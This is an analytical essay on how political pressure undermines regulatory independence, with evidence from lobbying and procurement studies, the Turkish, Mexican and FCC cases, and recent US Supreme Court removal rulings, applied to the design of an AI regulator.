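It is difficult to compare how regulators treat companies that spend money on politics and companies that don't, because companies choose whether to spend. *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that about half of SEC investigations involve companies that lobby, more than double the share of companies in general that do. A simple comparison will understate how much protection companies get from spending if those in the most trouble spend the most, and overstate it if the top spenders are big companies with good lawyers.

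Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, tried to deal with this problem for US banks. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Lambert used the instrumental variables method, which requires a factor that affects enforcement only by affecting whether a bank lobbies. If the factor affects enforcement in any other way, the estimate may be wrong. The banks that lobbied were riskier than the others, so greater safety probably doesn't explain why regulators acted against them less often. However, lobbyists may have given regulators useful information, and a Cato Institute brief on the paper accepts that this is hard to rule out.

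Legislators also seem to influence merger decisions. The FTC or the Justice Department reviews every significant US merger, and the House and Senate judiciary committees oversee both agencies (ProMarket, 2017). Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, found that companies based in the districts of powerful committee members got relatively favourable reviews. To test whether the link was causal, they used changes in the ties between companies and politicians that plausibly had nothing to do with the mergers. This is better evidence than a comparison of donors, but it concerns help for local companies, which many legislators would consider part of their job, and does not show that anyone punished a company.

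The SEC and the FTC were independent commissions during the years these studies cover. That gave them some protection from the president but little from Congress, which controls their budgets. An AI agency with the same legal protection would also depend on Congress for its budget, and some legislators would have a frontier developer or a large data centre in their district.

Elections affect regulators as well. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Liu and Ngo (2014) also found that banks in the United States were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. The reduction was twice as large where the governor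 controlled both houses of the legislature.

American governors' elections follow a fixed schedule that weak banks cannot affect, which makes the evidence of causation fairly strong. But the schedule is the same for every bank in a state, so these results suggest that politicians delay bad news, not that they favour particular banks. An AI agency might also delay bad news if it found a serious flaw in a widely used model shortly before an election.

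### Direction, capture and anticipation

Most of these studies show that connected companies did better, but they don't show how it happened. Politicians may have told officials what to decide or offered them something for it (political direction). Officials may have worked out what politicians wanted and done it without being asked (anticipation). The industry may also have got its way without a politician's help (capture).

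*Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting* (Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2023) gives an example of how officials can start to anticipate what a political appointee wants. The appointee praises a company over coffee, and a career official understands that their own promotion prospects would improve if the company got its "fair share" of contracts. Nobody gives an order, so a court or inspector would not find one.

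| | Direction | Capture | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes prevail | A politician's | The industry's | A politician's, as officials guess them |
| Likely evidence | Instructions, calls or threats | Close contact with the industry, or jobs in it | Often none |
| Typical pattern | Treatment depends on politics | Lenient treatment whichever party governs | Treatment depends on politics |
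| Would a ban on instructions help? | Yes, if officials obey it | No | Very little |

The tariff results fit direction or anticipation better than capture, because an industry that controlled its regulator would have no reason to hurt companies that gave to Democrats. The results on bank failures also count against capture, since a bank's influence over its supervisors should not disappear the day after an election. Lambert's finding does not depend on which party a bank supported, so capture could explain it. Correia's and Mehta's results suggest that legislators matter, but a regulator who fears a budget cut might help a senator's donors without hearing from the senator.

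Anticipation is the hardest of the three to prevent, because even officials whom nobody can dismiss may want a promotion or a second term. Hanretty and Koop studied chief executives of European regulators who left for political reasons. By far the largest group were those the government chose not to reappoint. In 2000, the British government did not reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers blamed the head's refusal to open politically inspired inquiries into industries where there was no evidence of wrongdoing, though others thought the head was not up to the job. For-cause removal protection would not have helped, because the term had ended.

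Close contact with politicians also makes their wishes easier to guess. If officials at the US government's AI testing centre report informally to the White House, they may learn which companies are out of favour even if nobody tells them to change a test result.

### Does legal independence reduce the bias?

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared the legal independence of regulators in seven sectors and 17 countries by adapting indices that economists had built for central banks. The index assigns numbers to features such as the length of the chief executive's term, the rules on dismissal, whether the chief executive can serve again or hold another government post, and whether the agency controls its own staff. It then combines these numbers into one score.

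The numbers are partly arbitrary, since nobody knows whether extending a term from five years to six adds as much independence as control over hiring does. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used data on 175 agencies to estimate how closely each legal feature went with the others. Rules against holding a second government post were a much better sign of an independent agency than rules about its budget. These estimates show which protections legislators tend to adopt together, but not which ones work.

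Hanretty and Koop tested whether legal protection works in practice, using data on 87 agencies and 321 chief executives in Western Europe. They counted how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and how quickly heads were replaced in general. Agencies with more legal protection were more independent on the combined measure, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law mattered far more. For Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed to be as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest legal protections in the sample.

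Even the modest effect is somewhat fragile. It appears only after adjusting for other differences between countries, since the simple correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). The result was also no longer statistically significant when the window after a change of government was nine or twelve months instead of six. The measure can also mislead, because an obedient chief executive can keep the job for years and make the agency look independent. Hanretty and Koop checked the careers of the longest-serving heads and found no sign that they had been obedient, but turnover doesn't measure how an agency treated any particular company.

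US government contracts provide more direct evidence. In *Partisan Procurement*, Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis (2021) analysed federal contracts from 2003 to 2015. When the White House changed parties, turnover increased among the companies that won contracts, but only at agencies where political appointees had the most influence. Dahlström and colleagues also found that cabinet departments, but not other agencies, awarded more contracts without real competition in battleground states around elections.

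Fazekas and colleagues scored nearly half a million large contracts from 2004 to 2015 for risk, using seven warning signs such as a single bidder or an unadvertised tender. An increase in a company's donations from $10,000 to $5 million was associated with a risk score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. In the agencies with the least protection from politicians, the same increase was associated with a further rise of a third of a standard deviation. Most of the effect came from donations to the president's party.

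A warning sign can appear without favouritism, because an agency may need something urgently or want a product that only one company makes. Fazekas and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing contracts for the same type of product, from the same agency, in the same state and congressional term. Differences between agencies were harder to account for. Politicians may have kept control of the agencies with the most useful favours to give, in which case the favours would explain the lack of independence rather than result from it.

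Fazekas and colleagues recount an episode from George W. Bush's presidency that avoids part of this problem because it took place within a single agency. A White House official briefed appointees at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and manages buildings for the government, and suggested that they use the agency's resources for political ends. Only one branch responded, and political appointees held two of its three most senior posts. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that senior career staff make an agency harder to direct.

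Protection from politicians therefore probably reduces favouritism, at least in contracting. The evidence is stronger for limiting the number of political appointees than for any particular clause in a statute. This evidence concerns favours from the president's side, and nobody has run a similar test of whether independent agencies punish fewer opponents.

### Why punishment is harder to measure

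A favour to a company usually leaves a record, such as a contract or an exemption, but a company that expects bad treatment may leave none because it never applies for anything. Fazekas and colleagues' data, for instance, contain only contracts that companies won, so a company that officials shut out does not appear in them.

Data that include refusals can mislead too. Suppose that 100 friendly companies and 100 critics have equally good cases on average, and that officials secretly halve every critic's chance of approval. All the friendly companies apply, and 20 succeed. The critics expect trouble, so only the 30 with the strongest cases apply. On the merits, 12 of them would succeed, but officials approve only six. A researcher would find an approval rate of 20% in both groups and no sign of punishment.

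Companies can learn to expect this kind of treatment, as investors did. In the tariff study, share prices rose about three percentage points more after an approval if the company's donations had leaned less towards Republicans, which suggests that investors had thought its chances were poor. Fotak and colleagues suggest that fear of retaliation may be one reason so many companies donate to both parties. When a company does this to protect itself, punishment becomes harder to detect because the company no longer looks like an opponent.

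Cancellations are better documented, but showing political bias in them still requires a fair comparison. NOTUS's *DOGE’s Multibillion-Dollar Contract Cuts Are Hitting Blue Districts Hardest* examined about 7,200 contracts that DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, listed as terminated. Only around 12% of those in the United States were for work in Republican districts. That low share could reflect punishment of Democratic areas, but it could also reflect the closure of the US Agency for International Development, which accounted for about half of the cancellations and whose contracts were mostly in or around Washington. One would also need to know how many contracts Republican districts had before the cuts.

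Another approach is to look for companies that appear once the pressure eases. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) compares local areas in India where politicians share power with those where one politician has more control. Where politicians shared power, approvals were faster and more companies entered heavily regulated industries. Entry by companies whose owners belonged to the same sub-caste as a local politician fell by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points relative to other companies. Some of the new companies had presumably stayed away because of how a single politician used the permit system, but they may have feared delays or demands for favours that any outsider would have faced, rather than punishment for opposing someone.

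Companies that leave can also be informative. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026) describes how Hungary's government changed regulations and introduced special taxes that put pressure on bank owners to sell. The study presents the rising profit shares in favoured sectors as only suggestive evidence of favouritism, and profits can rise for many other reasons.

None of these methods would work well for frontier AI, because there are too few companies and decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval rates from 14.6% to 11.2%, researchers would need roughly 1,500 decisions about each group of companies. An AI agency might not make that many decisions about frontier models even over decades. Anyone who suspects retaliation against a developer will therefore have to rely on the equal-treatment test and the details of the case.

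## How have other regulators lost their independence?

Turkey's president gained control of the central bank by changing the appointment rules and then dismissing governors. Mexico's governing party abolished seven autonomous bodies by amending the constitution. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) still has the structure that Congress gave it, but since 2025 its chair has used the agency's powers against broadcasters that the president had criticised. Because independence failed to some degree in all three cases, they cannot show how often legal protections hold, but they do show the order in which things went wrong.

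### Turkey's central bank

Until 2018, Turkish law gave the central bank's governor a fixed five-year term. That July, as the country moved to an executive presidency, decrees removed the term from the central bank law and let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor and deputy governors himself. For about a year, the bank remained more independent in practice than in law. In September 2018, during a currency crisis, it raised its main interest rate to 24%, although Erdoğan was publicly calling for lower rates.

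Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause high inflation, the reverse of what most economists think. The Conversation's *Turkey’s plunging lira* reports that he dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, Murat Çetinkaya, in July 2019, allegedly for refusing to cut rates and citing the bank's independence. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply, to below inflation. After 16 months, in November 2020, Erdoğan replaced him with Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, who raised rates again.

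On March 18, 2021, Ağbal raised the main interest rate from 17% to 19%. The next day, the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak asked on its front page on whose behalf he had done it, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. President Erdoğan dismissed him by decree that night, and no official reason was given, according to an AFP story carried by BSS (2021). The new governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a Yeni Şafak columnist and a former MP for the ruling party. DW's *Turkey* reports that he shared Erdoğan's view of interest rates. Ten days later, a deputy governor also lost his post without a stated reason (Daily Sabah, 2021).

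The lira fell by as much as 15% against the dollar when trading resumed on the Monday after the sacking, according to DW's *Turkey tries to control market plunge as bank chief sacked* (2021). Kavcıoğlu then kept the interest rate at 19% for six months. Fear of another fall may have delayed the cuts Erdoğan wanted, but the bank began cutting in September 2021. In October, Erdoğan removed two more deputy governors and another member of the rate-setting committee, and by December the rate was 14%.

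Official inflation reached about 85% in October 2022, and the bank kept cutting its interest rate, to 8.5% by February 2023. Energy prices pushed up inflation almost everywhere in 2022, but few countries came near 85%.

After his re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan chose a new finance minister and a new governor, and the bank reversed course and raised its main rate, which reached 50% in March 2024. Inflation was down to about 31% by the end of 2025. The bank's policy recovered more than its independence did. It could raise rates because Erdoğan now allowed it to, and he kept the power to choose and dismiss governors.

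The lira fell within one working day of Ağbal's dismissal, and the threat of such a fall gives a central bank weak protection. An AI testing agency would lack even that, because no market would react this way if a government replaced the agency's head with someone more obliging.

### Mexico's autonomous regulators

Mexico's regulators had much stronger legal protection. The constitution guaranteed the autonomy of the competition authority (Cofece), the telecoms regulator (IFT), and the freedom of information and data protection agency (INAI). The president could not dismiss their commissioners over a policy disagreement, and an ordinary law could not abolish the agencies.

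Mexico's regulators first ran into trouble over vacancies. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador left seats empty at Cofece, the competition regulator, until the Supreme Court ordered him in November 2022 to nominate commissioners. In April 2023, INAI, the transparency regulator, fell to four members, one fewer than it needed to hold a meeting, because the president had vetoed two nominees and the Senate had not filled the seats. It could not rule on requests for information for more than four months, until the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four members. These rulings protected both regulators for a time.

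In February 2024, López Obrador proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish both regulators, along with IFT and four other bodies that dealt with energy, education and social policy. He lacked the two-thirds majority he needed in Congress. His party, Morena, and its allies won a landslide in June, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, took up the plan. The lower house approved it in November by 347 votes to 128. PYMNTS, a business news site, noted that the coalition was still one vote short in the Senate.

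Mexico's Senate passed the amendment to abolish regulatory bodies by 86 votes to 42, according to Firstpost's *Mexico passes law to abolish regulatory bodies as Sheinbaum continues Obrador’s reforms*. That was the smallest possible two-thirds majority in the 128-seat chamber. By December 10, 21 of the 32 local legislatures had also approved it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Mexico Proposes Overhaul of Competition Authority in Constitutional Amendment* (2024). The amendment appeared in the official gazette on December 20, about three weeks after the Senate vote.

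Morena argued that the reform would streamline government and use money more efficiently, according to LatinNews' *Mexico bids farewell to autonomous agencies* (2024). The savings would go to a pension fund. The government could also claim a democratic mandate, since López Obrador had published the plan four months before an election his party won easily. Opposition parties, businesses and civil society groups replied that the aim was to concentrate power. The regulators were still active. In September 2024, for example, IFT fined a telecoms company 90.6 million pesos for paying distributors not to sell devices with competitors' SIM cards, according to Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025). But one fine cannot show whether IFT was worth its cost.

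The amendment treated the agencies very differently. Milenio's *Declaran constitucional la desaparición de órganos autónomos en México* (2024) lists where their work was to go. The energy ministry took over from the two energy regulators. Most of INAI's work passed to the anti-corruption ministry, so a ministry now helps decide which government records the public may see. Cofece's work went to a new competition authority, which also became responsible for competition in telecoms.

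That authority kept some protection. National Law Review's *Mexico Proposes Overhaul of Competition Authority in Constitutional Amendment* (2024) describes it as having its own assets and technical and operational independence. Congress created it in 2025 as the five-member National Antimonopoly Commission, and Cofece's last president became its first president. A separate telecoms commission is part of the government's digital agency.

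Trade may explain why Mexico treated its competition and telecoms regulators better than its transparency regulator. *Mexico amends plan to eliminate telecom regulator IFT* reports that the lower house adjusted the plan to comply with the USMCA, Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Investors had been especially worried about IFT. The transparency regulator had no comparable support from abroad.

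None of the seven bodies has been re-established. Their constitutional status had made it hard to remove individual commissioners, but once the government had the votes to amend the constitution, it could abolish whole institutions. A company challenging the new competition authority would also have less help from the courts. It could not have a decision suspended while it sued, and the specialised judges hearing the case would be elected by popular vote.

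### The FCC and the Paramount merger

The FCC licenses American television stations, and no company can buy a station without its approval. The FCC is the closest parallel to a body that licenses AI models, because it rules on named companies whose speech politicians may dislike. Congress gave it up to five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but never wrote into its statute that they can be removed only for cause. In 2026 it had only three commissioners, Republicans Brendan Carr (the chair) and Olivia Trusty and Democrat Anna Gomez.

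President Trump did not need to dismiss anyone to change the FCC's direction, because Carr was already a commissioner and a president may choose the chair. Trump did dismiss the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, and Gomez must have realized that she could be next. In December 2025, Carr told a Senate hearing that the FCC was not formally an independent agency, and the commission removed the word "independent" from its website the same day.

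The pressure on broadcasters had begun in January 2025. Carr's Democratic predecessor dismissed four complaints about election coverage and alleged misinformation. Days later, Carr's FCC revived the three against ABC, CBS and NBC but not the one against a Fox station. The Fox complaint differed in drawing on false claims about the 2020 election that had come to light in a defamation case, but it is hard to see why that made it the weakest. Carr also opened inquiries into diversity policies at the owners of NBC and ABC.

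CBS's parent company, Paramount, was especially vulnerable because it needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Trump was also suing CBS over its editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount settled for $16 million in early July 2025. The FCC approved the merger on July 24 by two votes to one.

Skydance had promised the FCC that the company's programming would reflect a range of political views and that an ombudsman would examine complaints of bias for two years. Carr welcomed these commitments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paramount, Skydance Win Merger Approval, Set Aug. 7 Closing Date* (2025). The consumer group Public Knowledge called them unprecedented merger conditions in *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*.

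Skydance's commitments may not legally have been conditions of the merger's approval. The FCC's order approving the deal, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), states in a footnote that the approval "is not conditional". The FCC instead counted Skydance's commitment to "viewpoint diversity" and "fair, unbiased, and fact-based reporting" among the merger's public benefits. It has long accepted voluntary promises from merging companies, and it also cited $1.5 billion in new capital for a heavily indebted company.

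But in the same order, the FCC refused a request from Hollywood unions to require a minimum amount of programming made by their members, explaining that the First Amendment and the Communications Act forbade such a condition. The commission therefore could not order a company to change its content, but it could approve a merger after the company had offered to do so. Paramount could have challenged an order in court, but its own promise left it nothing to challenge, and a company that has just won approval has no wish to sue. An AI developer that "volunteered" to drop a safety limit while it waited for a licence would be in the same position.

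Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, accused the "once-independent FCC" of using its power to push Paramount into settling Trump's lawsuit. The FCC maintained that the lawsuit was unrelated to its review. No public document proves a link, but the approval came three weeks after the settlement, which made people suspicious. Gomez had at least persuaded the chair to hold a public vote. She complained that the FCC had buried the outcome of earlier negotiations with Verizon and T-Mobile.

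### The early review of ABC's licences

In September 2025, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on ABC about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), responded, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," and said that if companies did not act on Kimmel, there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC's owner, Disney, suspended Kimmel's programme for several days. The FCC had made no decision, so there was nothing to appeal. Justice Neil Gorsuch later cited Carr's words in a Supreme Court opinion about the dangers of unchecked executive power, according to ABC (2026).

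The next dispute did produce a formal order. On April 27, 2026, Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. On April 28, the FCC told all eight ABC-owned television stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, though none of their licences was due for renewal before 2028. The FCC's *Order* (2026) gives its reasons in three short paragraphs. The head of a division in the Media Bureau issued it, so the commissioners did not vote on it, and Gomez had no chance to dissent before it took effect.

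The FCC defended the order in its *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026). Its lawyers wrote that the commission had been investigating possible racial and other discrimination at Disney for over a year. Disney sent its latest answers on April 21, staff found them inadequate, and the order followed a week later. FCC rules allow an early review when it is "essential" to an investigation. Broadcasters use valuable public airwaves for free, and in return they must serve the public interest. The stations could stay on the air during the review and any appeal. The Washington Examiner's *ABC objects to ‘unlawful’ early license renewal for television stations* reports that Carr insisted the decision had nothing to do with Kimmel.

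Disney's allegedly incomplete answers could plausibly also explain the timing, but the FCC's staff did not send Disney their eleven-page list of the problems until May 15, more than two weeks after the order. The procedure was also extraordinary. In *WABC TV Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal*, ABC's New York station points out that the FCC had not called in a licence early for over fifty years until the day before the ABC order, when it did so to another company, Bridge News. ABC was therefore not the only target, but one case from the day before is weak evidence that the procedure was normal. The station also asked why the FCC could not simply continue its existing discrimination inquiry.

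ABC sued the FCC in August. Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026) describes ABC as the first large media company to challenge the FCC's investigations in Trump's second term. The FCC replied that ABC should wait for a final decision and then go to an appeals court. It also doubted that a company with Disney's resources, including $94 billion in annual revenue, would be afraid to speak.

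Judge Loren AliKhan rejected these arguments on November 25 and temporarily blocked the review. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her as writing, "This is not a close case." She found that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also addressed Disney's size, holding that the possible loss of a licence would deter a broadcaster of ordinary firmness because it threatened the stations' existence. This reasoning would help a frontier developer, which is also likely to be rich and to depend on a government decision about its main product.

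The ruling is preliminary, and an appeals court may disagree. The FCC called it "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". Carr was still defiant on November 30, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026). By then the stations had been under threat for seven months.

ABC's stations kept broadcasting because the law extends a station's licence while a renewal is pending. Anthropic had no such protection in June 2026, when an export order led it to switch off two models the same day. An AI developer might also find retaliation harder to prove than ABC did. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists the speech that had offended the administration, including Kimmel's jokes, remarks on the talk show *The View* and the moderation of a presidential debate. All of it was ordinary broadcasting, and there was no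 disputed contract term that could have suggested another motive.

ABC's experience also suggests that concessions don't bring safety. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit, and in 2025 it still suspended Kimmel. Paramount got its merger, so conceding can work when a company needs a single decision. It is a poorer strategy for a company that needs the regulator's approval repeatedly, as a frontier developer would under a licensing system.

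### Comparing the routes

| Route | Example | First warning sign | What slowed it | Was independence restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Turkish governors, 2019–2021 | Loss of the governor's fixed term | No legal protection | No; the president still controls the post |
| Appointment of loyalists | Kavcıoğlu in Turkey | Dismissal of a governor who had raised rates | Possibly the fall in the lira | Partly; later governors raised rates with the president's consent |
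| Vacant seats | Cofece and INAI in Mexico | Delayed nominations | Supreme Court orders | Yes, until abolition |
| Abolition and transfer of powers | Seven Mexican bodies, 2024 | Vacant seats, then a published amendment | The two-thirds rule, until the 2024 election | No |
| Informal pressure | Carr's remarks about Kimmel | Revival of complaints against three networks | Nothing at the time | No |
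| Selective use of lawful powers | Early review of ABC's licences | Public demands by the president | A court, after seven months | Not yet; the injunction is temporary |

The table omits budget cuts because they were not decisive in any of the three cases. They are slow, and they weaken an agency that a government may prefer to use. For example, a president who wants to punish broadcasters has no reason to cut the budget of the agency that licenses them. Budget cuts are a greater danger to an agency, such as an AI testing centre, whose main power is to publish unwelcome findings.

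The routes also differ in how much political strength they require. Mexico's government needed a landslide and a Senate vote with none to spare. Erdoğan needed a new constitutional system, after which his signature was enough. Pressure on ABC in 2025 required only an agency chair willing to make a threat and a company willing to take it seriously. A well-drafted statute can do the least about this last, easiest route and the most about those that are already the most difficult.

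Politicians attacked the regulators publicly early on in all three cases, but such attacks are too common to be a good warning sign on their own. Many of the central banks in Binder's study had faced pressure, and most did not end up like Turkey's. Changes in who appoints officials or who makes decisions are rarer and more informative. Turkey abolished its central bank governor's fixed term a year before the first dismissal, and seats in Mexico were already empty more than a year before the amendment. By this standard, the transfer of much of CAISI's role to the National Security Agency and the White House in 2026 was a more serious warning sign than any politician's complaint about Anthropic.

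Regulators have rarely regained their independence, because somebody in power has to give up control over them. Turkey's inflation became painful enough to make Erdoğan change his policy, but not the law. Few voters would notice a comparable failure in AI testing until a dangerous model had caused harm. A new president might also find it convenient to inherit a testing centre that takes instructions from the president.

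## Can the United States still create an independent AI agency?

The United States probably can no longer create an independent agency to regulate AI companies. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and its reasoning would cover almost any body that licenses or restricts AI models. Congress can probably still protect a body that only tests models and reports the results. It can also make a regulator under presidential control harder to misuse, but most ways of doing that would slow the regulator down.

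### The classic design

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with the features that Americans came to associate with an independent agency. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) lists five commissioners, staggered seven-year terms and a limit of three from any one party. The president appointed the commissioners with Senate approval but could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

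In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, holding that the FTC exercised no executive power. The commission helped Congress by investigating and writing reports, and it helped the courts by, for example, recommending remedies in antitrust cases. The Court called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

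Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on the same pattern, and it was still the obvious model in 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body, and Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would have given a five-member commission power over online platforms and AI.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said they did not fit his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because *Humphrey's Executor* still bound them. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

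Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them, and voters then know whom to blame. The FTC uses it in three ways. It writes rules with the force of law, including rules on what counts as an "unfair or deceptive" practice. It judges cases itself and, before any court has heard them, can order companies to comply or face penalties. It also chooses which companies to sue in federal court and what to ask for.

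An AI regulator would do much the same work as the FTC. It would write safety standards, decide whether a model met them and take developers to court if they ignored its decisions. Refusing a licence carries out a law against a private company as clearly as anything the FTC does.

Roberts also doubted that independence had ever kept politics out, because agencies shielded from the president tend to answer more to Congress. Evidence on merger reviews partly supports him, though it concerns favours for local companies rather than punishment of critics.

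Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the Constitution never mentions a power to remove officials, and that Congress had been creating agencies of this kind since 1887. She argued that protection from dismissal kept an agency from being "turned against political enemies with one hand" while granting favours to allies with the other. She warned that the other safeguards lose much of their force without that protection. A president can get around a party limit by firing everyone from the opposing party, and can end any fixed term early.

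Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of this worry. He wrote that a business that is out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution under new regulations from a third. He wants courts to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to agencies. If they do, courts might strike down a law that simply told an agency to keep AI "safe", and Congress would have to define the risks and models the law covered. Those definitions would also make it harder for officials to invent a reason for acting against one developer.

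Congress could still write the old protection into an AI law and hope that the Court would accept it. But in earlier cases the Court struck out the protection and left the agency's powers intact, so legislators who voted for an independent regulator could end up with a powerful one that answered to the president. They could guard against this by providing that the powers lapse if the protection falls, but a court ruling could then suddenly leave nobody regulating AI.

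### Trump v. Cook

The Court reached the opposite result in the Federal Reserve's case, which it decided the same day by five votes to four. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) let Cook stay in her post while her lawsuit continued.

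The Court held that a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before being dismissed. Trump's social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet that standard. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the allegations were true and whether they would justify dismissal. It also upheld the Fed's for-cause removal protection, although the government had not challenged it.

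The majority treated the Fed differently for historical reasons. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, had directors who answered only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed just five of the 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin a national bank's credit, and the majority saw the Fed as continuing their practice of limiting presidential control.

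This argument has weaknesses. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks, unlike the Fed, did not regulate anyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, saw a serious tension between the two decisions, and a critique in Just Security calls the history faulty. Practical fears probably mattered too. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that he would not risk destabilising the economy by leaving the Fed's status uncertain. Judges are unlikely to have similar fears about an AI agency that does not yet exist.

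### Could an AI body claim an exception?

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for a precedent from the founding era before allowing another exception to the president's removal power. The early Congresses created no agency closely resembling an AI regulator.

A lawyer could argue more abstractly that the founders insulated the national bank because suspicion of political interference would itself do damage, and that such suspicion also does damage in AI if it makes developers hide what they know. But the same argument could be made for nuclear safety, elections or consumer protection, so a court that accepted it would undo most of *Slaughter*.

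Congress could not easily solve the problem by giving AI oversight to the Fed, either. In a footnote, the majority in *Cook* warned that it was not suggesting Congress could add regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy.

A body with no regulatory power has a better chance of being independent. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, and he cited an older case that treats investigating and informing as such assistance. An office working for Congress, as GAO does, could test models and publish the results under a director whom the president could not fire. It could not block a release or fine a developer, but its reports would give outsiders evidence for the equal-treatment test, now that CAISI has stopped publishing. The office would need access to the models, which developers could grant voluntarily or Congress could require.

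It is not certain that even an office that only tested AI models could be independent. Sotomayor's list of agencies that the ruling may affect includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The government has also tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay during the lawsuit without deciding who was right. The Copyright Office issues regulations, though, so an office that only tested models would be in a stronger position.

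Congress might also be able to limit the president's power to fire the judges of a specialised court that heard developers' appeals. *Slaughter* left open whether the president can fire judges of courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

### White House review of agency rules

The president had already gained some control over independent agencies before *Slaughter*. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has for decades reviewed economically important rules from ordinary executive agencies. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended this review to many independent agencies. The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but covered its supervision of banks. Even if *Slaughter* had gone the other way, an AI commission would probably have had to send its major rules to the White House.

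The review covers general rules, on which elected politicians have a fair claim to the final say, but not decisions about one company's model. There are so few frontier developers, however, that a general rule could single out one of them, for example by setting a threshold for computing power or capability that only its models exceed.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes several tools Congress still has after the ruling, and warns that some of them could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They would apply to an AI regulator roughly as follows.

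| Tool | How it could restrain a president | Cost in speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Firing too many members stops the agency's work | Urgent decisions wait until new members arrive | A president may want the agency to stop |
| Supermajority vote | Decisions need support from the other party | Negotiation before each decision, and sometimes deadlock | A minority can block justified action |
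| Senate confirmation | Senators can reject a loyalist | Weeks or months to fill a post | No protection after the appointment |
| Required procedures | Officials must give notice, evidence and reasons | Days to months, depending on the steps | Exceptions for emergencies |
| Narrower powers | Officials have fewer ways to hurt a company | None for ordinary cases, but a new danger may need a new law | Other agencies keep their own powers |

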